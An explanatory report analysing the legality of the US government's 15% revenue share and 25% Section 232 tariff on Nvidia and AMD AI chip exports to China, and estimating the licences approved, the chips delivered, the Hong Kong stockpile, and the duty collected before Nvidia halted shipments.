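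A 15% share of revenue looks much worse than the harbour charge by these tests. Nvidia would owe $1.5 million on $10 million of H20 sales and $150 million on $1 billion, though officials might do about the same work on both applications. The rate is 120 times the one the Court rejected. The share also applied only to two chips sold to one country, so it was not a general tax that happened to reach exporters. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the money would pay down the national debt, which is hard to reconcile with a fee that covers the cost of a service. The Cato Institute, a think tank, published an article calling the arrangement likely unconstitutional.

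### The defences of the 15%

The government's best answer to the Export Clause was that the chips came from Taiwan. American export rules cover some foreign-made goods, including those with more than a minimal amount of American content, so Nvidia can need a US licence for a chip that never enters the United States. But the clause protects goods "exported from any State", and an H20 that goes straight from Taiwan to China doesn't obviously qualify. A post on the Cato Institute's website accepted that the constitutional case would be weaker for such shipments. Vivian Dong, a former litigator who works for a legal advocacy group concerned with the safety of science and technology, writes in *Trump’s Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* (2026) that some cases support this narrower reading, but the Supreme Court hasn't squarely ruled on it.

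In Reason's *Trump Administration Plans To Tax More American Companies on Overseas Sales* (2025), Clark Packard, a trade specialist at Cato, suggested that the Export Clause might not apply, because it limits Congress and the president had imposed this charge. But he also pointed out that the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax. If the payment was a tax, Trump had no authority to impose it, whatever the Export Clause means.

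Dong develops that objection through *National Cable Television Association v. United States*, in which the Supreme Court distinguished fees that cover the cost of a particular service from charges that raise money for the government generally. An agency can collect such fees under a broad grant of authority, but raising general revenue is taxation, for which the president needs clear permission from Congress. Trump had described the 15% as payment to the country in return for granting the licences, and he cited no law that authorized it.

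The companies' consent is weak evidence that the payment was a contract instead of a tax. A company can agree to pay for something it has no right to receive, and by Trump's account, Huang had bargained him down from 20%. But an exporter can avoid any export tax by keeping its goods at home, as U.S. Shoe could have done. The evidence that both companies agreed is also mixed. AMD's chief executive said it was ready to pay, while Nvidia's top lawyer told Congress that he had refused.

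The government's contribution as a business partner is also unclear. The Tax Policy Center, a research group, pointed out that the government would share the profits without taking any risk. The government put up no money and supplied no chips. It had only the licence to offer, and Congress had already legislated on charging for export licences.

### The ban on licence fees

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, as printed in the U.S. Code (2023), provides that "no fee may be charged in connection with" submitting, processing or considering a licence application. Several former officials cited this provision within days of the August 2025 announcement, according to Export Compliance Daily. The ban makes no exception for a company that agrees to pay. It also applies wherever the chips are shipped from, so the Taiwan defence doesn't help the government here. The Cato post about such shipments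 reached the same conclusion.

A government lawyer could still argue that the 15% was outside the ban. The licences didn't list the payment as a condition. Nvidia could have applied, received its licence, sold nothing and owed nothing, so in a sense it paid for sales rather than for the handling of an application. On that reading, the ban covers filing fees but not a price for approval.

This reading seems too narrow, because it would stop the bureau from charging $500 to read an application but allow it to take hundreds of millions of dollars for approving it. The phrase "in connection with" is also broad, and Dong notes that the payments applied to exactly the sales that the licences authorized. Still, no court appears to have interpreted the ban, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), a legal analysis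 by Congress's nonpartisan research staff, so any prediction is less certain than the wording suggests. Even so, the fee ban is the strongest objection to the 15%, since it doesn't depend on the arguments about Taiwan or what counts as a tax.

### Why nobody brought the case to court

American courts hear a case only if the plaintiff has standing, which means showing that it suffered a concrete injury, that the disputed act caused the injury, and that a ruling would remedy it. IBM and U.S. Shoe easily met this requirement because each had paid and wanted its money back.

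Nvidia and AMD would have had the simplest claims, but little reason to bring them. As the Congressional Research Service observes, the government might then refuse licences to a company that defeated the charge. Nvidia seems to have found it safer not to pay, which saved it the 15% without a lawsuit and left it with nothing to ask a court to refund. Any claim by AMD would depend on whether it paid, which isn't publicly known.

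Dong argues that many others could sue:

- Huawei, Cambricon and other sellers of AI chips in China, which face more competition;
- cloud companies such as Amazon and Oracle, which could lose Chinese customers who now rent chips abroad;
- AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, whose Chinese rivals gain computing power;
- American buyers who wait longer or pay more for chips;
- companies such as Apple and Qualcomm, which compete with Nvidia for TSMC's factory capacity.

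All of these plaintiffs would be complaining about the effects of the licences, so they would have to show that the payment led the government to issue the licences. That would be difficult for the H20, because the government had promised the licences in July 2025, before Trump and Huang settled on 15% in August. A judge could conclude that Nvidia would have received them anyway. The link between payment and permission is closer for the H200, because Trump announced them together.

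The remedy is also a problem. If a court cancelled only the payment, Huawei would still have to compete with Nvidia's chips, possibly at lower prices. These plaintiffs would need the court to cancel the licences too. Dong thinks a ruling against the condition would offer redress, but that assumes the government wouldn't then grant the licences without the payment.

Chinese buyers and American states could complain about the payment itself. A buyer could sue if Nvidia passed on the cost, though Dong considers such a suit very unlikely because the buyers mostly want the chips. A state that taxes part of Nvidia's net income could argue that the payment reduced that income. That argument depends on Nvidia having paid, so it would probably fail for the H20.

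Courts also have limited power to review the bureau's export control decisions, because Congress exempted those decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law under which people usually challenge federal agencies. A court can still intervene when an agency plainly breaks a specific and mandatory prohibition, but the plaintiffs in two earlier cases against the bureau could not identify one. Dong thinks the fee ban is specific enough and adds that constitutional claims remain open in any case.

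The closest thing to a direct challenge came from two Nvidia shareholders, who sued the company in a Delaware state court in January 2026, citing the fee ban. They asked for access to company records, not for an order cancelling the arrangement, so the judge didn't need to decide whether the government could collect the money.

### How the 25% duty works

For the H200, the administration used a law that expressly covers imports, Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962. It lets the president "adjust the imports" of a product if the Commerce Department finds that they threaten national security. The department had opened an investigation into semiconductors in April 2025, and it sent Trump its report on December 22, two weeks after he announced the H200 decision. On January 14, 2026, he signed Proclamation 11002, published in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors,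 Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026). The duty it imposed took effect the next day.

The proclamation doesn't mention sales to China. It produces the 25% only in combination with the bureau's export rule, in four steps:

1. TSMC makes the chip in Taiwan. Nvidia brings it to the United States because, as Covington notes, shipments from abroad don't get the easier licence review.
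2. The importer declares the chip to customs and pays 25% of its value, unless an exemption applies.
3. A laboratory carries out the required tests.
4. Nvidia exports the chip to China under its licence, without getting the duty back.

Importers can usually reclaim most of the duty on goods they later export, a refund called drawback, but the proclamation rules this out. Otherwise, the government would have had to return most of the money on the chips it wanted to charge for. The exclusion suggests the administration had exports in mind, although earlier Section 232 tariffs on steel and aluminium also excluded drawback.

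The proclamation is less clear about foreign trade zones, sites inside the country where companies can hold goods before formally importing them. A covered chip that enters a zone becomes subject to the duty "upon entry for consumption", meaning when it leaves the zone for the American market. If a laboratory tested a chip in a zone and Nvidia then exported it, the duty might never apply. The proclamation doesn't expressly deal with that case, but the bureau could presumably refuse a licence to anyone who tried it.

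The duty applies to chips within two narrow ranges of TPP and memory bandwidth, and to products that contain those chips. An importer of an H200 server could therefore owe 25% of the value of the whole machine.

| Chip | TPP | TPP range for the duty | Memory bandwidth, gigabytes per second | Bandwidth range for the duty | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 14,000 to 17,500 | 4,800 | 4,500 to 5,000 | Yes |
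| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 20,800 to 21,100 | 6,000 | 5,800 to 6,200 | Yes |
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | None | 4,000 | None | No |
| Nvidia B300 (Blackwell) | 54,000 | None | 8,000 | None | No |

The ranges identify the two products without naming them. They exclude the H20, so the proclamation gave the older 15% share no legal basis.

Most domestic uses are exempt. Importers pay no tariff on chips for American data centres, repairs, research and development, start-ups, consumer electronics, civil industry outside data centres, or the public sector. The Commerce Secretary can exempt any other use that helps the American technology supply chain. A Washington Post explanation quoted by Reason (2026) says the tariff would apply to the H200 and MI325X "only if they are destined for customers in other nations". *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*, an analysis by the law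 firm White & Case, says only that the tariff is unlikely to apply to chips that stay in the country.

That caution is justified, because the annex to the proclamation counts a site as a data centre only if it needs more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI. A large bank that imported H200s for a 20-megawatt site might therefore have to pay the duty, unless it qualified in some other way or the Secretary exempted it. Few buyers are likely to be in this position, but they matter to the legal argument.

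### Is it really a duty on imports?

Supporters of the 25% tariff can cite the Supreme Court's reading of Section 232, but the 15% revenue share never had support of this kind. In 1976 the Court held that the president could use Section 232 to impose licence fees on imports. In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, decided on February 20, 2026, the justices struck down tariffs that Trump had imposed under an emergency powers law, but contrasted that law with Section 232, which they said does authorize duties.

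It is unclear whether this duty adjusts imports in response to a threat. The department found that the United States fully manufactures only about 10% of the chips it needs and so depends on foreign suppliers. An H200 that passes briefly through an American laboratory on its way to China doesn't add to that dependence. Chips imported for use in American data centres do, but they are mostly exempt. The duty doesn't cover Blackwell chips, which are the more important import for American AI companies. The Congressional Research Service suggests that a court might see the administration as "adjusting imports to impose tariffs" instead of the reverse, since the bureau's own rule brings the China-bound chips into the country.

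The same analysis sets out the best replies. Some domestic importers might have to pay the duty, and the 100-megawatt definition partly supports this. The tariff also gives manufacturers at least some reason to build factories in the United States, because they could escape the duty by making China-bound chips there. The proclamation describes the duty as a first phase, with broader chip tariffs possible after trade negotiations, which might explain why the duty covers so little. Courts have also traditionally given presidents some leeway under Section 232, but that leeway may be shrinking because in 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes.

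Lawyers also disagree about whether the duty avoids the ban on licence fees. ArentFox Schiff thought the tariff might let the government collect its 25% without breaking the ban. The importer pays customs under one statute, while the bureau considers the licence under another and charges nothing. Dong calls this separation "formal, not functional", because the government has only changed where it collects the money. A congressional letter published by Rep. Amo's office had already called the announced 25% "likely illegal" on the same ground, and warned that it would reward the government for approving more chips.

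The government has a stronger defence under the fee ban for the 25% than it had for the 15%, but it could still lose. Trump presented the payment and the permission as one bargain, and the two documents came out within a day of each other. A judge who reads "in connection with" broadly could rely on those facts to find that the ban applies. But if the judge looks mainly at the form of the charge, it is an ordinary customs duty, which a bank with a small data centre might owe as well as a licence applicant.

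### Is it an export tax under another name?

The administration gave up its best defence under the Export Clause by sending H200s through the United States. H20s could go straight from Taiwan to China, but H200s sold under the new rule leave from an American state. As Dong points out, this makes the constitutional argument against the 25% stronger than the one against the 15%.

The government would reply that it collects the money when the chips arrive, and that the Constitution allows duties on imports. The IBM decision gives this some support, since Congress may tax goods before they enter the course of exportation, but the tax must treat similar goods alike. Here, two identical H200s can arrive on the same aircraft, and the importer pays nothing on the one for a large American data centre and 25% on the one for Alibaba. The rate depends on where the chip is going, which makes the charge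 very close to a duty imposed because of "intended exportation".

The chips may also already be in the course of exportation when they reach the United States. Nvidia intends from the start to send them on, and it would have little reason to bring them from Taiwan if the bureau didn't require the test. If the chips are already in the course of exportation, the duty would be forbidden even if it applied to everyone alike.

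Calling the duty a fee for the security review wouldn't make it lawful, and the administration doesn't appear to have made that argument. If customs valued each chip at the reported price of $27,000, the duty would be $67.5 million on a shipment of 10,000 chips and half that on a shipment of 5,000, even if the laboratory tested the same number of samples from each. The laboratory is also a private business that charges separately for its work, so the duty doesn't pay for the test.

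According to CNAS, the testing rule checks that the chips match the licence application and might plausibly also serve as a workaround for the ban on export tariffs. That check is a real purpose but doesn't fully explain the route, since officials could perhaps have accepted tests in Taiwan.

The stronger argument is that the government's cut is an export tax, but the Congressional Research Service considers the outcome uncertain, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on a scheme quite like this. The result would depend largely on whether the justices focused on where the money is collected or on who ultimately pays it. In both IBM and U.S. Shoe, the Court gave more weight to a charge's practical effect than to its label.

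Congress could repeal the fee ban or amend Section 232 to authorize the duty. But if the duty is an export tax, no statute could make it lawful, because the Export Clause binds Congress too.

### What has happened in court since

Other tariff cases have gone badly for the administration, but none concerned the chip duty or Section 232, so they do not settle whether that duty is lawful. After the Supreme Court's February ruling, the administration relied on Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974 and lost in the Court of International Trade. It then turned to Section 301 of the same act. On August 3, 2026, 25 states challenged the resulting tariffs of 10% or 12.5% on goods from 60 trading partners, according to Xinhua's *25 U.S. states sue Trump administration over Section 301 tariffs* (2026).

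The states' lawsuit shows that plenty of plaintiffs were willing to fight Trump's tariffs. The difference is probably that broad tariffs raise prices for American families and businesses, whereas the chip duty falls on a few companies that need the government's permission to make the sale. A domestic importer with a data centre below 100 megawatts might be the most promising challenger, since it could pay the duty and sue for a refund without putting a China licence at risk. It could argue that Section 232 doesn't authorize the charge, but it would have no Export Clause claim because it wouldn't be exporting anything. The Commerce Secretary could also end the dispute by granting it an exemption.

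Members of Congress can investigate without having standing to sue. On November 12, 2026, Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Richard Neal, the senior Democrats on Congress's two tax and trade committees, opened an inquiry into the licences and the duty. Their letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, published by the Senate Finance Committee (2026), called the duty an apparent attempt to disguise an unconstitutional export tax as a national security tariff. They asked Lutnick to preserve the department's records on Nvidia's licence applications and on the Section 232 investigation, whose report the department had still not published in March. Those records could show whether officials required American testing to inspect the chips or to create an import they could tax.

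## How many chips reached China, and what did the government collect?

Between December 2025 and May 2026, the Commerce Department approved exports of 879,868 AI chips to Chinese companies, and probably about a tenth had reached them by November. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026. The 25% tariff on those chips would have raised about $600 million if customs valued them at their sale price, and perhaps a quarter of that if it used their manufacturing cost. On November 17, Nvidia said it was no longer shipping.

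### The licences

On November 19, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, made the number of approvals public by releasing Commerce Department records on the applications. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, according to the committee's accompanying press release, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026) gives the exact number as 3,444,160 and adds that the approvals came from 21 applications for Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X.

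The committee named four of the buyers:

| Buyer | Chips approved | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent and its subsidiaries | 150,000 | 17.0% |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | 8.5% |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 4.9% |
| BYD | 4,000 | 0.5% |
| All others | 607,868 | 69.1% |
| **Total** | **879,868** | **100%** |

The "others" probably include ByteDance, TikTok's owner. Reuters reported that the US government had approved ByteDance and nine other Chinese companies to buy H200s.

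Officials approved only about one chip in four, but the January rule's cap on total sales may explain that ratio. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) estimated the cap at the equivalent of about 890,000 H200s, and the approvals came to 99% of that estimate. If CNAS was about right, officials had to turn down most of the 3.4 million chips whatever they thought of the buyers, so the ratio is weak evidence of careful screening. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, cited it as a sign that officials weren't approving everything "willy nilly", as quoted in Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026).

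Requests for H200s exceeded the cap. On December 19, 2025, less than two weeks after President Trump announced the policy and before the department had written it into a rule, Nvidia applied to sell 445,000 H200s to Tencent, about half of the allowance for all of China. Tencent eventually received approval for about a third of the chips requested.

### Who the buyers were

All four named companies, which together account for 31% of the approved chips, are on the Defense Department's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies. Chris McGuire, the former US official who had opposed the sales, called their share "astonishing" and questioned whether the Commerce Department had done any serious security review. He said the chips had been sent to China, but the 31% figure matches the companies' share of approvals, and there is no public breakdown of deliveries by company.

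The department can partly defend its approvals, because the Pentagon added some of the buyers to its list of military companies only after officials had cleared their licences, and being listed doesn't by itself rule a buyer out. But Tencent, which received the largest approval of the four, was already on the list in January, so officials knew about its listing when they approved 150,000 chips for it.

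Mast was more concerned about the intermediaries. Nvidia's applications named two companies, Maginfra and New Matrix, that he called "fake companies" and suspected smuggling fronts. The New York Times had reported in November that they had empty offices and connections to companies under national security sanctions. Neither company replied to CNBC's requests for comment. The committee's press release called them only "possible" fronts. Mast said it would be a great concern "if" the bureau had approved sales to them, so his remarks don't establish that either company received a chip.

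Every application rated as "low" the risk that the chips would be diverted to someone other than the approved buyer. That is hard to believe of every sale, because smugglers had already been carrying the product into China in large numbers. The exporters had an interest in a low rating, and the Bureau of Industry and Security had limited means of checking it. The bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, had described its enforcement unit as overburdened when he asked for a $215 million budget increase at a House hearing in July, according to Legis1.

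Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, said the bureau "seemed to approve licenses for advanced chips to China with little scrutiny". The bureau replied that several agencies take part in each decision and that Congress had received information about denials as well as approvals. An Nvidia spokesperson said the review took "more than half a year" and that the approvals came with strict conditions. The records cover less than six months after Trump's announcement, so Nvidia must have been counting preparations before the announcement or licences issued after the records end.

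The Senate Banking Committee may learn more. Its chairman, Tim Scott, announced on November 18 that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Jensen Huang, who had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before, had agreed to testify.

### What the Chinese government let in

As of the bureau's May 11, 2026 summary, officials still listed the approved licences as "approved, not shipped", five months after Trump's announcement and almost four months after the rule took effect. The Chinese government had reportedly told technology companies in January to pause their H200 orders.

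When Nvidia reported its results for the quarter that ended in April, it forecast revenue of $91.0 billion for the next quarter and assumed that none of it would come from AI chips for Chinese data centres.

Kessler gave the first official confirmation of H200 shipments at the hearing on July 14, when he said there had been "very few." Sales then grew, and by early November several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, people familiar with the matter told Reuters.

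Those companies wanted far more than that. Tencent alone had US approval for fifteen times as many. The rest of the supply was apparently in Hong Kong. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), which carries the Reuters report, cites two people familiar with the matter who said about 600,000 H200s were in storage there, waiting to go to the mainland. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so a seller needs a licence to ship an H200 there. But Hong Kong has its own customs border with the mainland, and goods can wait there until Beijing allows them across.

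Prices on the mainland also point to a shortage. A Chinese university agreed in October to pay 437,350 yuan each (roughly $62,000 at 7 yuan to the dollar) for two H200 cards, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment as China Has Yet to Approve*. That is more than twice the $27,000 price Nvidia was reportedly offering Chinese customers. Part of the difference is normal, because a university buying two cards pays taxes and a reseller's markup and has no bargaining power. But a quoted price for a server with eight of the chips had roughly tripled in a year, which doesn't usually happen to an ageing product when supply is plentiful.

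The amounts suggest that Chinese officials were rationing the H200. Several companies each obtained about 10,000 chips, so there was no complete ban. Imports weren't free either, because chips were still sitting in Hong Kong warehouses. Rationing fits the approval process that regulators were discussing in December 2025, according to the consultancy Trivium China. This policy gives the largest developers some fast chips for their hardest work and leaves most of the demand to Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers.

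### Does the Hong Kong figure fit Nvidia's revenue?

Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, became interim chief executive after Huang's resignation. She told investors on November 17 that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper data-centre products to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. At the reported price, this is enough for about 89,000 H200s:

$2.4 billion ÷ $27,000 ≈ 89,000

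The true number could be lower. If Nvidia added the 25% tariff to the price, each chip cost $33,750 and the same revenue would represent about 71,000 chips. Some of the revenue may also have come from the H20, another Hopper product that some Chinese customers were still licensed to buy, although demand for it had been very weak.

These numbers agree well with the reported deliveries. If six to nine companies each obtained about 10,000 chips, the total would be 60,000 to 90,000. The numbers are also close to the 40,000 to 80,000 chips Nvidia had planned to send in its first Chinese orders.

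The $2.4 billion in revenue Kress reported is far too small to account for the stockpile of 600,000 chips. At $27,000 each, those chips would be worth $16.2 billion, nearly seven times as much. If the $2.4 billion had paid for all of them, Nvidia would have sold each H200 for $4,000, about a third of the price of an H20.

Revenue recorded in other quarters can't explain the number of chips reported in Hong Kong. The chips were still unshipped in May, so any earlier revenue would have to fall in the quarter that ended in late July. Nvidia reported $96.2 billion for that quarter, $5.2 billion above the midpoint of its forecast. Even if all of the extra came from H200s for China, which is very unlikely given how few Kessler said had shipped by mid-July, it would account for about 193,000 chips. Adding the 89,000 gives 282,000, less than half the number reported in Hong Kong. The sales can't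 have come after October 25 either, because Kress said the forecast for the current quarter didn't include any.

That leaves three main explanations. First, Nvidia, or a company storing the chips for it, may still own them. A seller normally records revenue when the customer takes control of the goods, so moving unsold chips to Hong Kong would not count as a sale. Nvidia had enough chips for this to be possible, with about 700,000 H200s in stock early in the year, but it would have had to send most of them to Hong Kong without being sure it could sell them there.

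Alternatively, some of the chips may have come through other channels. Kress's figure covers only what Nvidia counted as licensed sales to China. A server maker might have bought H200s for customers elsewhere and then moved them to Hong Kong, with or without permission. Few people would know the full count, so the two anonymous Reuters sources could also have been wrong, or could have included chips that customers had ordered but not yet received.

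Unsold stock accounts for the largest share of the gap, so it is the most plausible of the three explanations, but the number needs better evidence. Nvidia's reported revenue is the safer guide to how many chips it sold, since a company can face legal action for misreporting revenue. But that revenue doesn't cover AMD, and the committee's total doesn't separate AMD's approvals from Nvidia's. AMD said only that it complies with export law, so the number of MI325X chips that reached China is unknown.

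The $2.4 billion was 2.1% of Nvidia's $115.8 billion revenue for the quarter. It was 40 times what the company made from all the H20s it sold under the August 2025 licences, but about half of the $4.6 billion it made from H20s in the last quarter before the April 2025 ban.

Nvidia's business with Chinese customers was much larger than its licensed chip sales. Customers in China and Hong Kong accounted for about $11 billion, or about 9.5% of total revenue. The $8.6 billion that did not come from licensed chips may include graphics cards for gamers, networking equipment and products for data centres in other countries. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research, wrote in November that Nvidia had done nothing to ease growing concern about its sales to Asian data centres that serve Chinese AI developers.

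### What did the tariff raise?

The government does not appear to have published its receipts from the chip tariff, so outsiders have to estimate them. The simplest method applies the rate to Nvidia's sales:

25% × $2.4 billion = $600 million

This assumes that the importer declared each chip at the price the Chinese customer paid. But the customs value is normally what the importer paid the foreign seller. If a server maker bought the chips from Nvidia and imported them, that price would be close to Nvidia's selling price. If Nvidia imported them itself from its manufacturers, the price could be much closer to the cost of making them.

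Nvidia's gross margin in the quarter was 74.8%, which means that its products cost it about 25 cents for each dollar of sales. Applying that average to the licensed chips gives:

25.2% × $2.4 billion ≈ $605 million

25% × $605 million ≈ $151 million

In that case, the government would have collected about 6% of the sale price, well below the 25% cut Trump had announced. The $151 million is a rough lower estimate, because the H200's margin may differ from the company average and customs can reject the declared value or add some costs to it. Any H20s in the $2.4 billion would reduce both estimates because they are exempt, while duty on complete servers would raise both.

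The stockpile in Hong Kong could matter more than any of this, because any licensed H200 there should have passed through US customs first. The tariff was due, with no refund, whether or not a Chinese customer took delivery.

| Chips that entered the United States | Duty at the sale price | Duty at Nvidia's average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Those behind the $2.4 billion of sales | $600 million | About $150 million |
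| The 600,000 reported in Hong Kong, at $27,000 each | About $4.1 billion | About $1.0 billion |

If all the chips in Hong Kong were licensed, the U.S. government may have collected more on the H200s that Beijing kept out than on those it let in. Nvidia would have paid that money without knowing whether it could sell the chips, which is a reason to doubt that the stockpile is as large as reported or that all of it came by the licensed route. Nvidia's accounts don't show whether it paid. A $4.1 billion expense would have lowered the quarter's gross margin by about 3.5 percentage points, and the margin fell by only 0.2 points. But companies usually add import duty to the recorded cost of their stock and count it as an expense only when they sell the goods.

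Even the lower estimate of $151 million is more than twice the $67.5 million that the 15% share of H20 and MI308 sales could have raised if both companies had paid in full. But it is far less than the $5.9 billion that the approvals might have brought in. That figure is a quarter of the about $23.8 billion that the 879,868 chips would have sold for at $27,000 each.

### Nvidia stops shipping

On the November 17 call, Kress told investors, "we are no longer shipping licenced Hopper data centre products to China". She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. The company's forecast of $130 billion for the quarter ending in January 2027 assumed no revenue from AI chips for Chinese data centres, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Nvidia had made the same assumption in the spring and was shipping H200s a few months later, so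 the forecast would have meant little without Kress's statement that shipments had stopped.

Beijing's import limits are the most likely commercial reason. Patrick Moorhead of the research firm Moor Insights & Strategy told CNBC that the limits had held back sales. If hundreds of thousands of H200s were already waiting in Hong Kong, sending more would have cost Nvidia duty and storage without bringing in revenue. But the limits had been in place for most of the year, and Nvidia had still sold $2.4 billion of chips in three months. The limits therefore don't fully explain why it would give up the small lots that Chinese officials were allowing in.

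Politics in Washington better explains the timing. Unpunished cases of chip smuggling had drawn attention and increased the pressure on the administration to crack down.

On the day of the earnings call, Nvidia's board also announced a committee to oversee national security policy, export controls and trade risk, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The company's first chair, Harvey Jones, said the board recognized that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", as quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). A board worried about investigations and new legislation might well decide that 2% of revenue wasn't worth the trouble, but neither Jones nor Kress gave this as the reason for the halt.

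### The new rule on data centres abroad

The day before Nvidia's call, the Commerce Department issued an interim final rule to stop Chinese companies from renting Nvidia's computing power at data centres in third countries. Such a rule takes effect before the agency has dealt with public comments. Inquisitr reported that the Bureau of Industry and Security credited the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with both the decision to write the rule and its text. It is strange for the bureau to credit others with its own regulation, and this suggests that it had lost some control over export policy or wanted others to answer for the change.

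The new rule did not replace the H200 policy. It covers chips outside China that Chinese companies use over the internet, while the January rule covers chips exported to China. Three days after issuing the new rule, the department said its approach to H200 licences "is based on" the January rule. Nvidia also said it had halted despite having licences. Exporters could therefore still apply to sell H200s to China in late November, and Nvidia's decision to stop was its own.

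The two policies affect each other. As long as Chinese developers could rent newer chips in places such as Malaysia, they could manage with few imported H200s, and Beijing could ration imports with less harm to its AI industry. If officials enforce the new rule, Chinese companies will need more computing power at home. They might press harder for access to the H200s in Hong Kong, or Beijing might take the rule as proof that relying on American suppliers is dangerous and send the companies to Huawei. But rentals are hard to police because a Chinese developer can rent computing power through a foreign company.

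### The results against the forecasts

McGuire's December 2025 warning was based on China buying 3 million H200s in 2026. About 89,000 were delivered, or 3% of that. CNAS and the Institute for Progress started from the legal ceiling of 800,000 to 1 million chips, and deliveries were about a tenth of that. Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's 2026 chips would have the computing power of about 880,000 H200s. By that estimate, the licensed sales added roughly 10% to China's new supply that year instead of doubling it. The deliveries were also less than a seventh of the median estimate for smuggling through 2025.

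The critics were much more accurate about what Washington would permit. They had feared that officials would approve sales up to the cap, and approvals came within about 1% of CNAS's estimate of that cap. McGuire had also argued that a strict reading of the January rule would block most or all sales, but the bureau evidently read it less strictly. Trivium's analysts did best, predicting the day after Trump's announcement that Beijing would not allow large-scale imports.

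Supporters had hoped the sales would take customers from Huawei, but 89,000 chips were too few to do that when Chinese companies had asked for millions. The sales brought some revenue to Nvidia and the government. They also gave a few large Chinese developers chips that run Nvidia's software, though with only 10,000 chips each, those developers would still have needed other suppliers for most of their work.

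The chips in Hong Kong could still change these numbers. If there really are 600,000 and Beijing lets them in, they would add about two-thirds as much computing power as Huawei's 2026 output, bringing the total close to what CNAS had expected. Nvidia's halt might not prevent this if Chinese customers or their suppliers already own the chips. If Nvidia owns them, it would have to resume deliveries first.
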